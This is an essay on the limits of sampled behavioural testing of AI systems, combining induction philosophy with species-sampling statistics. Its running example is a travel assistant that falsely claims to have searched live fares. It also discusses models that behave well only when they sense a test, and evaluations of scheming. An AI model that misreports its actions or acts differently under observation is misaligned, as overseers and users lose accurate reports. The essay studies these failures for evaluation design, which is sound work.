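# Whether sampled behavioural testing can reveal failures its designers did not anticipate

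## What a sampled behavioural test is and what counts as an unanticipated failure

A sampled behavioural test judges an AI system by running it on a finite set of test cases and scoring what it does. Such tests measure, for example, the share of coding tasks a model completes or the share of harmful requests it refuses. Most are black-box tests, meaning that the evaluator uses only the system's inputs and outputs. Evaluators sample because a system that accepts free text has more possible inputs than anyone could run. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, points out that black-box testing can be exhaustive only for systems with no memory and a finite set of inputs, such as simple logic circuits.

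Evaluators usually set the scoring rules before the first run, which lets them compare two systems, or one system before and after a change, on equal terms. Setting the rules first is also why people disagree about whether these tests can reveal kinds of failure their designers never thought of, or can only estimate how often the kinds they did think of occur.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a company builds a travel assistant, a language model that can search live fares and answer travellers' questions. Before release, its evaluators put together 1,000 prompts about flights, hotels, baggage and visas. They score each reply for accuracy (whether its facts match a reference answer) and for refusals (whether the assistant declined a question it should have answered, or answered one it should have declined). The assistant also has a flaw nobody on the team has considered. It sometimes tells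 the traveller it has just checked live prices when it has not run a search.

The 1,000 prompts represent a much larger population of situations, each with its own probability, which evaluators call the input distribution. The designer decides which situations it includes and how much weight each one gets, either by drawing at random from real traffic or by filling the categories on a list. If the team writes only single questions, adding more of them won't test how the model handles a twenty-turn conversation.

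The environment is everything the system can act on during a test, such as tools, databases, files and simulated users. It matters a great deal for an agent, a model that takes actions through tools, but hardly at all for a model that only answers questions. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that manage someone's daily affairs, defines a task as five things: the starting state of a simulated world, a timeline of events, the services the agent may use, a persona with its preferences and permissions, and a set of weighted yes-or-no checks for scoring. All five exist before the agent acts. In the travel test, someone has likewise decided, perhaps without noticing, whether the simulated fare service is ever slow.

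The transcript is the full record of what the system was given, said and did in one run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The outcome can't show whether the travel assistant really searched for fares or only pretended to, because a fare search changes nothing in any database. Only the list of tool calls can show this, and the designer chooses whether to keep that list.

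The grader, which software testers call an oracle, decides whether an output is a failure. It may be a rule in code, a person, or another language model (a judge model). In Sifakis's formulation, a system S in a test context C turns an input x into an output y = C[S](x), and the oracle evaluates a property P(x, y), which is true when y is a successful response to x. The oracle checks only P, so if P means "the fare in the reply matches the reference fare", an assistant that guessed the right fare passes. A fixed rule can also fail a good response. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and so failed the test as written, although its solution served the customer better.

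The last step is to average the verdicts into a summary score. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes between accuracy on the test's fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second reading of the score is broader, but it still covers only questions similar to the ones somebody chose for the test.

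Systems that behave differently can also receive the same score. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) states this formally: a metric M does not identify a property φ if two agents A and B can have M(A) = M(B) while φ(A) ≠ φ(B). Suppose assistant A searches before every price claim, while B only pretends to search in one case out of twenty but guesses well. Their accuracy and refusal scores will be the same. If B guesses badly, its accuracy drops, but the scores show only a few more wrong fares, not the pretence that produced them.

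### Three grades of novelty

"New" can mean several things here, and much of the disagreement turns on which one a person has in mind.

A new instance is another case of a type of failure that the test already lists. For example, the assistant tells a traveller that an airline allows 23 kilograms of baggage when the limit is 20. Nobody foresaw that particular mistake, but the accuracy rule covers it because "wrong fact" was on the score sheet.

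A new kind of failure is one that the test does not name but that breaks a norm people already accept. The pretended price check is an example, because the team had written no rule about claiming a search that the assistant never ran, but everyone on the team would agree once they saw it that an assistant must not do this. A kind is a type of failure that someone can describe in a sentence and then look for in other cases, rather than a single bad output.

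If no accepted norm yet covers a behaviour, someone has to set a new standard before it can be judged a failure. Suppose the assistant does run a search, the fare service returns prices it stored nine minutes earlier, and the assistant calls them live. The company, the airlines and the travellers may never have had a reason to decide how old a fare can be and still count as live. Someone has to set that limit before anyone can count violations of it, and collecting more transcripts cannot replace that decision.

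These borders are open to argument, because whether a failure is new depends on how broad the existing categories are. The pretended check is only a new instance if the category covers every false statement, and no failure would ever be new under a heading like "does something bad". It is more useful to judge by the rule as the grader applies it. The team's accuracy rule compares fares, baggage limits and visa terms with reference answers, none of which record what the assistant did in the preceding ten seconds, so by this measure the pretended check is a new kind of failure. *Creativity identified with transformation* quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden drawing a similar line for ideas. An idea is merely novel if the rules behind familiar ideas can also describe or produce it, and original if they cannot. Scoring rules can separate new instances from new kinds of failure in the same way.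 The border between a new kind and a new standard is even less clear, since someone could argue that the old norm against misleading customers already covers a nine-minute-old fare.

### Unanticipated by whom

A failure can be new to a test's designers but well known elsewhere. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) makes the same distinction for ideas. If a girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to knitting, her idea is new to her but not new in history.

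A failure is unanticipated by a test's design if the designers chose no input to provoke it and wrote no rule to score it. It is unknown to everyone if nobody has described it. The first definition depends on the design, not on what the designers privately thought. If an evaluator worried that a model might pretend to search, but did not add an input or a scoring rule for it, that failure is still unanticipated by the design.

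The pretended price check is unanticipated only in the narrower sense. The grader in *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of personalised consumer tasks, must verify that any file the model claims to have made exists, and may give credit only for actions the model completed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise distinguishes the statement "I have booked the flight" from the final state of the environment. A travel company that had studied either paper would probably have written a rule about claimed searches.

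That makes the example a fairly easy one, which affects what we can conclude from it. Every failure unknown to everyone is also unanticipated by any given design, so an argument that testing cannot find what its design leaves out would, if sound, cover both kinds of failure. But when a test reveals something its designers missed, that may be because a reader or a judge model had encountered the pattern elsewhere. Such a success is weak evidence that testing can reveal patterns nobody has encountered.

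### Five steps from a failure to a discovery

Software testers have a standard account of what must happen for a flaw in a system to lead to a failure they can observe. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026), a set of lecture slides at the University of Virginia, gives four conditions. The test must reach the faulty code. The code must then put the program into an incorrect state ("infection"), and that state must carry through to the output or final state ("propagation"). Finally, the tester must observe some of the incorrect part ("revealability").

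The slides use a short function that should count the zeros in a list but starts from the second entry. Given 4, 6, 0, it returns 1, which is correct even though it skipped the first entry. Given 0, 4, 6, it returns 0, which is wrong. A travel assistant that pretends to search and happens to quote the right fare is like the function given 4, 6, 0, because its output is correct but its process is faulty.

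In this tradition a test case consists of an input and an expected result, so the tester knows beforehand what a right answer looks like. No one has written down the expected result for an unanticipated failure. Revealing one therefore takes a good deal of work, which can be divided into five steps, and the travel test can stall at any of them.

1. Reach: an input triggers the failure. Suppose the assistant pretends only when the fare service is slow. In the test environment the service always responds at once, and all 1,000 prompts go by without a single pretended check.
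2. Record: the transcript shows the failure. Now the service is sometimes slow and the assistant pretends in 30 runs, but the team has stored only the final replies. "I've just checked live prices" reads the same with or without a search behind it.
3. Recognise: someone sees that it is wrong. The team has kept the tool calls, and in 30 transcripts the search is missing. The fares in those replies match the reference answers, so all 30 pass, and nobody opens the files.
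4. Describe: someone states the failure as a general hypothesis. A reviewer opens one of the 30, notices the missing search and writes "odd glitch, run 412". The note covers one run. "When the fare service is slow, the assistant claims a search it did not make" would cover runs that nobody has looked at yet. Getting from the odd case to that sentence is the hypothesis-generating step.
5. Confirm: new tests bear the hypothesis out. The reviewer writes the sentence, but the team never runs fresh prompts against a slow service. Perhaps the logging software dropped some entries and the assistant had searched after all.

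People say that a test "revealed" a failure both when the evidence is in a file after the second step and when somebody understands it after the fourth or fifth. The word "discovered" has the same ambiguity in the history of science. Thomas Kuhn's chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argues that discovering a new sort of phenomenon means recognising "both that something is and what it is". By Kuhn's account, several chemists of the early 1770s must have had oxygen-enriched air in a vessel without knowing it. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he took it for ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then thought burning bodies gave off.

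Part of this story closely resembles the travel test. Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested the new gas with the standard check for the "goodness" of air. They mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Ordinary air left one volume. The new gas left nearly the same, so both men classed it as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried other proportions and found that with four times as much nitric oxide, almost nothing remained. The new gas had been in the sample from the start, but the standard check had given a normal result.

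### Two positions

Opinions about what sampled tests can find lean towards one of two positions, though few people hold either in its pure form.

On the extrapolation view, sampled testing can only extend known categories to more cases. The designer picks the situations and the grader, and the test measures how often the grader reaches each verdict in those situations. A larger sample only makes that frequency more precise. In Sifakis's notation, the appeal of this view is that once the tester has fixed the property P, no number of verdicts on P amounts to a verdict on some other property Q. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the milder claim that the evaluations of its time were extremely likely to overlook important threats or to draw out less than a system's full abilities. Better practice might answer that criticism, whereas the extrapolation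 view concerns what sampled testing can do in principle.

On the broad-sample view, a wide enough sample will show whatever is there. If the assistant pretends to have checked something in 3% of ordinary conversations, then 1,000 ordinary conversations will contain about 30 pretended checks, whether or not anyone expected them. The best-known slogan for this kind of optimism comes from Eric Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often*, which is about open-source software: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond was describing a large crowd of users and programmers who look at what goes wrong, not a large number of inputs. He also records a correction from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who said that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and who thought finding it was harder.

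Part of the dispute is about what counts as part of a test. If a test consists only of inputs, fixed rules and a score, the extrapolation view is close to true by definition, since an accuracy score measures only accuracy. But evaluators also keep transcripts, and some read them. Anthropic credits manual transcript review with catching subtle problems that automated checks miss, and user feedback with surfacing problems the developers did not anticipate. If reading transcripts counts as part of testing, defenders of the extrapolation view have to show that readers cannot use a few odd transcripts to identify a category of failure they did not already have in mind. Defenders of the broad-sample view have to give a reason to expect that someone will recognise and describe the failures in the logs, because their argument about the 30 conversations addresses only reaching the failure and, with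 good logs, recording it.

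## The argument that sampling can only extrapolate

The extrapolation view draws on the old philosophical problem of how to justify inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. Anyone who uses a test score to predict later behaviour makes that inference.

### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher David Hume used bread as his example in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a 1748 chapter. Bread has nourished people before, so they expect the next loaf of the same colour and texture to nourish them too. They can perceive the colour and texture, but not what makes bread nourishing, which Hume called its "secret powers". Past meals show only that those loaves nourished those people at those times. Hume asked "why this experience should be extended to future times, and to other objects" that may be similar only in appearance.

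Hume considered two possible justifications for expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us, and rejected both. Logic can't justify the expectation, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the next loaf will look the same and fail to nourish. Experience can't justify it either, because every argument from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, and using such an argument to prove that assumption is circular. Hume did not advise people to give up the expectation, but he concluded that they do not reach it by reasoning, just as a child who has touched a candle flame avoids the next one without working through an argument.

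An evaluator doing black-box testing is in much the same position as Hume's bread-eater, able to see the replies but not what causes them. But Hume's problem is too general to settle anything about tests in particular. It applies as much to the claim that a known failure will recur tomorrow as to any claim about unknown failures. Anyone who distrusted sampled tests on Hume's grounds would also have to distrust the evidence that bridges are safe and that aspirin works.

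The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a narrower problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using a word he invented, "grue". Chow's *Goodman's original definition of grue* collects the exact wording of the definition from several editions. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if no one examines it before t and it is blue. Let t be midnight tonight. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, so it is also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for an emerald first examined tomorrow.

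The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but so would a definition of "green" written in terms of "grue" and "bleen", a partner word Goodman defined by swapping the colours. People who had grown up with those two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and it would look contrived to them. Goodman answered that people are entitled to project words that are entrenched, meaning that they have a history of successful use in earlier predictions. This describes fairly well what people do, but it helps less with language models, because hardly any description of their behaviour has a long record.

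Test data support a projection only relative to the predicates someone has chosen to describe them. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this point to a set of legal questions that a model answers well. An evaluator could describe the success as general legal reasoning, as answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied, or as recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every scored answer, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires the model to find current law and compare sources. Reynolds adds that more questions written under the same narrow rule may not help distinguish the descriptions.

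### A grue-like predicate for tests

Suppose the travel assistant passes all 1,000 prompts, and the logs show a search before every price claim. We could describe its behaviour as "searches before every price claim" or as "searches when the prompt looks like a test, and otherwise pretends to". Test prompts tend to be single questions with correct spelling and no small talk, so both descriptions fit all 1,000 runs, but they may imply different behaviour when a tired traveller is typing on a phone. A third description, "searches when the fare service responds immediately", also fits the runs and involves no sensitivity to tests.

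Chow stresses that all emeralds can be grue without any of them changing colour, as long as people happen to examine the green ones first. Likewise, the assistant can start behaving badly after release without its habits changing, if the evaluators looked only at situations where those habits produce good behaviour.

Language models can often tell a test from real use, so their behaviour could depend on whether they are being tested, whereas nobody has a reason to think that an emerald's colour depends on who has looked at it. Evaluators therefore can't dismiss the odd-sounding predicate as a philosopher's invention.

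In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) states the idea mathematically. He considers a model with a hidden switch that some inputs turn on. These trigger inputs make up at most a share ε of the test distribution and at least a larger share δ of real use. On every other input, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, bought by someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

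In m independent tests, the chance of meeting at least one trigger is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. An evaluator who meets none cannot distinguish the model from its safe twin and has to give both the same risk estimate, which must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that, for any estimation method, the worst-case expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs. If triggers are 1 in 100,000 test inputs (ε) but 20% of real use (δ), L is 1 and the evaluator runs 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.05 on a risk scale from 0 to 1. This worst-case result shows what evaluators could miss if a model has such a switch, but it gives no reason to think that a particular model has one.

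Random sampling also avoids more of Goodman's problem than the examples suggest, because evaluators don't need to pick the right predicate in advance to get a representative sample. If they draw 1,000 conversations at random from real traffic, conversations with a slow fare service will turn up in roughly their true proportion, even if nobody on the team has thought about slow services. But random sampling can't handle a property that depends on whether someone is examining the case, as grue does. "Behaves well when the prompt looks like a test" is such a property whenever testing changes how the prompts look.

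### What a clean run supports

Sampling theory does allow some firm conclusions. Suppose evaluators run n independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, a single test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

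Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.3%. If the true failure rate were higher, the tests would find at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety. Researchers can apply it to subgroups of patients, and the same can be done with subgroups of prompts in tests of AI systems, but the upper limit on the failure rate is then much higher. If only 40 of the 1,000 travel prompts concern visas, a run with no failures puts the failure rate on visa questions below about 7.5%, compared with 0.3% for the full set.

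The same formula gives the chance that a failure appears at all.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 100 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 95% | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 300,000 |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about ten failures a day in an assistant that handles a million conversations daily.

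Familiar failures can be this rare too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with data on what people ask chatbots. The model refused 97.8% of the benchmark's self-harm prompts, and such prompts make up about 5 in 10,000 real queries. Multiplying the 2.2% it did not refuse by that share gives roughly 1 unrefused prompt in 100,000 queries. A test made up entirely of self-harm prompts would show about 22 cases per 1,000, while 1,000 random queries would have about a 1% chance of showing any. Evaluators who know what they are looking for can write prompts that make a rare failure much more common in a test. Nobody can deliberately do that for a kind of failure they haven't thought of, which is a point in favour of the extrapolation view.

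The 3/n bound depends on three assumptions, and each can fail without any sign in the score.

The tests have to be independent. Suppose the team made its 1,000 prompts by putting 20 city names into each of 50 templates. If a failure depends on the template and not on the city, the team has effectively run only 50 tests, and the bound is about 6%. Outside reviewers raised the same issue about Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals of their own. One of their objections in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) was that the tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested.

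Extrapolation also assumes that later use follows the same distribution as the tests. A new model version, a slower fare service or a different group of customers can make this assumption false, and a larger sample from the old distribution will not make it true.

Finally, the grader has to notice the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, warns against accepting a report of zero side effects without asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the grader notices a failure with probability s, the chance that one test produces a visible failure is p × s, and the bound becomes 3/(n × s). A grader that catches half of all failures doubles the bound to 0.6%. If the grader can never notice a certain kind of failure, s is zero for that kind, and the clean run puts no limit on how often it occurs.

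However, the bound can also cover kinds of failure that nobody has named. Suppose someone reads all 1,000 transcripts in full, would recognise any failure in them, and finds none. The 0.3% limit then applies to all kinds of failure combined. It is a large assumption that the reader would recognise every failure.

### The premises of the argument

The extrapolation view can now be stated as an argument with three premises:

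1. A test result is a count of verdicts under a scoring rule that someone fixed beforehand.
2. A count supports only claims about how often that rule gives that verdict in the sampled population.
3. A new kind of failure has no scoring rule.

If the premises were true, a test result would carry no information about new kinds of failure. Each premise is close to the truth but has a weak point.

The claim that a test result is a count describes common practice well. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166, or 79%, used the proportion of binary outcomes such as pass or fail as their main or only measure. Official advice is similar. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells outside evaluators to define precisely and in advance what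 they are measuring, partly because the definition limits what they may later claim from the results.

But a test run produces transcripts as well as a score, and a person can read the 30 with a missing search even if the score doesn't reflect them. Evaluators also don't always fix the scoring rule beforehand. The Network's guidance lets them refine the criteria for open-ended tasks after seeing early outputs, as long as they record each change and the reason for it. An evaluator who notices the missing searches in a first batch can add a rule before scoring the rest. The premise is true if "result" means only the final score, but those who think sampling can reveal unanticipated failures don't need to claim that the score alone reveals the pretence.

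The premise about what a count can support is sound advice against over-reading scores. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors write "observed frequency" instead of "probability", which invites readers to apply the number to situations outside the test. But the premise overlooks what people can learn from the pattern of counts. Suppose reviewers sort the failures in 1,000 transcripts into kinds and find twelve, seven of which occurred only once. They have good reason to expect new kinds in another 1,000 transcripts. They would have much less reason if all twelve had occurred dozens of times. Statisticians have estimators for the chance that the next case will belong to an unseen kind, so testers may be able to use a sample to measure how often new kinds appear.

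An unexpected change in an ordinary score can also point to something new. If the travel assistant's accuracy is 96% on most days and 81% on one afternoon, somebody will probably look into that afternoon and may find that the fare service was slow. The old rule about accuracy does not describe the pretended search, but the team can use the drop to decide where to look. This works only if the team keeps the separate results. Reynolds shows that an average can erase item-level differences needed for a later inference, and an overall accuracy of 95% would hide the bad afternoon.

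The remaining premise is that a new kind of failure has no scoring rule. This is true of narrow rules such as "the fare matches the reference fare". But a team could also ask its grader, "Would a reasonable traveller object to anything in this record?" That rule covers the pretended price check, although nobody had it in mind when writing the rule. The pretence still counts as new, because a category broad enough to include a failure does not give anyone a description to search for.

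Broad rules also have drawbacks. The verdict "a traveller would object" doesn't identify what was wrong, and two graders may apply the rule differently, which makes comparisons between systems unreliable. Graders also have to recognise a failure without being told what it looks like. Evaluators therefore have an incentive to avoid broad rules. The Network's guidance warns that automated grading creates pressure to measure what a machine can easily score, at the expense of what evaluators want to know. And if no accepted norm covers a behaviour, as with the nine-minute-old fares, even a broad rule gives no clear verdict until someone sets a standard.

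The argument therefore doesn't prove that testing can't reveal new kinds of failure, but it is partly right. A sample can put an upper bound on how often unlisted failures occur, if the grader would notice them, and it may indicate how many kinds haven't been found yet. But these numbers don't describe any particular failure, such as the assistant claiming to have made a search it did not make when the fare service is slow. Somebody has to think of that hypothesis, and Charles Peirce and Karl Popper both distinguished this step from testing it.

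### The assumption that the list of threats is complete

In November 2024, Barnett and Thiergart made a related argument about AI regulation in *Declare and Justify*, a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They asked which assumptions must hold before a regulator can treat a good test result as evidence of safety, and proposed that regulation require developers to state and justify them.

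Three of the assumptions are needed to infer from a clean result that a system is safe. Comprehensive threat modelling means that the evaluators have thought of every way the system could cause serious harm. Proxy task validity means that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous tasks they stand in for. Adequate capability elicitation means that the evaluators got the model to show its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that without such assumptions, a result supports no conclusion beyond the specific tests.

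Barnett and Thiergart thought the assumptions were easier to justify for some dangers than for others. They thought developers could plausibly justify a list of threats when the danger is a person misusing the model, but not when it is the model acting on its own. That distinction seems reasonable, because security experts have long experience of what criminals and terrorists try to do and what they need to do it, but there is no comparable record of what a highly capable AI system might try. Where developers cannot justify the assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require a halt to AI development.

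The argument resembles Hume's in one respect. Evaluators can't use clean results to prove that their list of threats is complete, because the tests came from the list. But Barnett and Thiergart's argument doesn't rule out showing that the list is incomplete, which takes only one serious failure that no item on the list covers. Their argument is a strong reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a much weaker reason to think that testing can't uncover a missing threat.

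No revised version of the paper or direct reply to it seems to have been published, but later work bears on the completeness assumption. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sets out a procedure in which evaluators first identify the decision that the test should inform, and then the relevant threat models and risk scenarios. From these they derive the capabilities a model would need to cause the harm, and they set a threshold above which a capability counts as dangerous. If evaluators leave a threat off the list, they set no capability test or threshold for it, so a model can stay below every threshold even though the list is incomplete.

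*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a partial remedy in its checklist for developers writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It suggests including at least one threat that nobody in the literature is discussing. This may make people less attached to their first list, but adding one threat does not make the list complete, and that threat comes from the developers' imagination, not from the tests.

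AI companies had made few formal commitments to identify previously unknown risks by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Most companies scored close to zero on such commitments, and their policies concentrated on set categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may look for unknown risks without promising to.

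Yu and colleagues classified 170 of 210 benchmarks as covering only known, predefined risks, and just two as addressing risks nobody had foreseen. They take those two as evidence that suitable methods can uncover unanticipated behaviour, such as herding among groups of AI agents. If they are right, benchmarks usually miss new kinds of failure at least as much because of how people build them as because of any limit on sampling. But two cases are not many, and it is unclear how much of the discovery came from the scores and how much from the people who interpreted them.

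Evaluators have made some progress towards declaring their assumptions. Under the Network's July 2026 guidance, they should state what a test covers and acknowledge what it leaves out, but they need not show that their list of threats is complete. Only 72 of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review, about a third, specified which risks they covered. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) describes a similar problem in tests for misuse. Evaluators still rely on unstated assumptions about the attacker's skills and resources, so two teams can report different results for the same model without noticing that they assumed different attackers.

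## Estimating the chance of a failure kind not yet seen

Evaluators may never be able to prove that their list of failure kinds is complete, but they can estimate how often a kind outside it will turn up. Ecologists face the same task with species. If an ecologist's traps keep catching new beetle species, there are probably more to come, although the ecologist can't say what they will look like. Statisticians have worked on this species-sampling problem since the 1940s, and its roots go back to early probability theory.

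### Laplace's rule and De Morgan's extra slot

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for predicting the next outcome when the list of possible outcomes is fixed. If there are t possible outcomes, and outcome j has occurred n_j times in N trials, the chance that it occurs next is

(n_j + 1)/(N + t)

The added 1 keeps a listed outcome that hasn't happened yet from getting a probability of zero. Suppose graders sort 1,000 of the travel assistant's replies into 960 correct answers, 30 wrong facts and 10 wrong refusals. Laplace's rule gives these outcomes probabilities of 961/1003, 31/1003 and 11/1003. These add up to 1, so any outcome not on the list, such as the assistant pretending to have checked a price, gets a probability of zero.

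In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan added one more slot for "not yet observed". The chance of each known outcome becomes (n_j + 1)/(N + t + 1), which leaves 1/(N + t + 1) for a new outcome. In the travel example that is 1/1004, or about 0.1%.

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) describes an urn that produces De Morgan's numbers. It starts with t coloured balls, one for each known outcome, and a black ball called the mutator. Anyone who draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour, and anyone who draws the mutator puts it back with a ball of a new colour. After N draws the urn holds N + t + 1 balls, and only one is the mutator, so the chance that the next draw adds a new colour is 1/(N + t + 1), which falls as N grows but never reaches zero.

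The mutator can have a weight θ (theta), as if it were θ balls instead of one. The chance of a new colour is then θ/(N + t + θ). For the 1,000 travel replies, this is about 0.1% if θ is 1 and about 1% if θ is 10. De Morgan didn't explain why the weight should be 1, or why anyone should use this rule rather than another with an extra slot.

### Partitions instead of labels

Someone who has never thought of pretended price checks can't judge how likely they are. In the usual Bayesian method, a person assigns a probability to every possible outcome beforehand and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. Zabell points out that this method has no place for an outcome nobody had considered, which is different from one considered and judged impossible. The solution is to assign probabilities to patterns of "same kind as before" and "different kind" rather than to named outcomes.

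Suppose reviewers read five failed transcripts and label them, in order, "wrong fare, needless refusal, wrong fare, wrong fare, pretended check". Nobody could have listed that sequence as a possibility without already having the last label. But the team could have considered the partition {1, 3, 4}, {2}, {5} before testing began, because grouping the transcripts this way requires only a judgement about whether two failures are of the same kind.

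Zabell then assumes that the order of the cases doesn't matter, so two partitions with the same group sizes are equally probable. For example, {1, 3, 4}, {2}, {5} is as likely as {2, 3, 5}, {1}, {4}. Statisticians call a random partition with this property exchangeable.

In 1978 the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman proved that anyone who makes this assumption about an endless series of cases is reasoning as if each kind has a fixed but unknown frequency. They can have beliefs about how common the most common kind is, the second most common, and so on, without knowing what any of these kinds will be. For example, before reading any transcripts, a tester could sensibly believe that the third most common failure probably affects about 1% of conversations.

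The frequencies in Kingman's theorem may add up to less than 1. The remainder belongs to kinds that occur once and never return. Every other kind that appears in an endless series returns infinitely often. A single sighting can't show which sort a new kind is. Zabell finds the same thought in Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in the 1760s. Price wrote that the first throw of an unfamiliar die shows only that it has the side that came up. Likewise, a reviewer who finds one transcript with a missing search can't tell from it alone whether the cause is a logging error that will never recur or a habit of the assistant.

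Kingman's work also gives a justification for De Morgan's rule. Under the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution, one standard way of expressing ignorance about the frequencies, the chance of a new kind is θ/(N + θ). When θ is 1, this is De Morgan's rule for someone who starts with no known outcomes.

But the rule uses only the number of cases the team has read, not what they contained, so the chance of a new kind is the same after 1,000 transcripts whether they showed two kinds or fifty. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for “species-sampling” problems*, review a more general model in which the chance is (θ + kα)/(θ + n), where n is the number of cases, k is the number of kinds so far and α is at least 0 and less than 1. If θ is 1 and α is 0.5, then after 1,000 transcripts the chance of a new kind is 0.2% with two kinds and 2.6% with fifty. They prove that with enough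 data a statistician can learn α but not θ, so the estimate always depends somewhat on the initial guess about θ.

### The Good–Turing estimate

While working on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, Alan Turing noticed that counting how many items had appeared exactly once, exactly twice and so on gives information about the probabilities of all the items.

Zabell illustrates this with a die that favours one unknown side, while the other five are equally likely. In 100 throws, side one comes up 20 times. If each of the other sides comes up 16 times, side one is probably the favoured side, and a reasonable estimate of its chance is 20%. If side two comes up 40 times instead, side two is the favoured side. Side one is then one of five equally likely sides that came up 60 times in total, so its estimated chance is 12%. The estimate for side one therefore depends on the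 counts for the other sides as well as its own.

I. J. Good, who had been Turing's statistical assistant, published the resulting method in 1953. To estimate the chance that the next case will be of a kind not yet seen, divide the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, by the number of cases, n:

chance of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

To see why this works, suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts from randomly chosen conversations, each sorted into one kind of failure or into "no failure", which counts as one very common kind. A transcript whose kind occurs only once would have been new to someone who had read the other 9,999. If there are six such transcripts, that is 6 in 10,000, so the team can estimate that the next transcript has about a 0.06% chance of showing a new kind.

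*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, sets out the mathematical argument. If a kind has probability p, the chance that it is missing from n cases is (1 − p)^n. Adding up p(1 − p)^n over all kinds gives the average chance that the next case is of a new kind. In a sample of n + 1 cases, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the same sum multiplied by n + 1. Dividing that expected number by n + 1 therefore gives this average chance, whatever the kinds are and however many there are.

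In an assistant that handles a million conversations a day, 0.06% is about 600 conversations a day with kinds of failure that did not occur in the sample. The team counted the failures it had seen and used those counts to predict how often kinds that nobody has named will occur. The premise that a count supports only claims about its own scoring rule needs a qualification, because counts from a sorting rule also support a claim about how often sorting will require a new category.

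A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen kinds as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If three kinds occurred twice in the 10,000 transcripts, the estimate is 36/6, or six unseen kinds. This is usually a lower bound, because a very rare kind has almost no effect on the counts.

Both estimates rest on very few observations. Another 10,000 transcripts from the same traffic could easily give three or ten instead of six. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies Good–Turing to facts that occur only once in a model's training data, relies on a mathematical guarantee that holds for every distribution. For 10,000 cases at 95% confidence, the guarantee allows the true chance of novelty to differ from its average by about two percentage points, over thirty times the estimate of 0.06%. The error will normally be much smaller than this,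 but 0.06% is still a rough figure.

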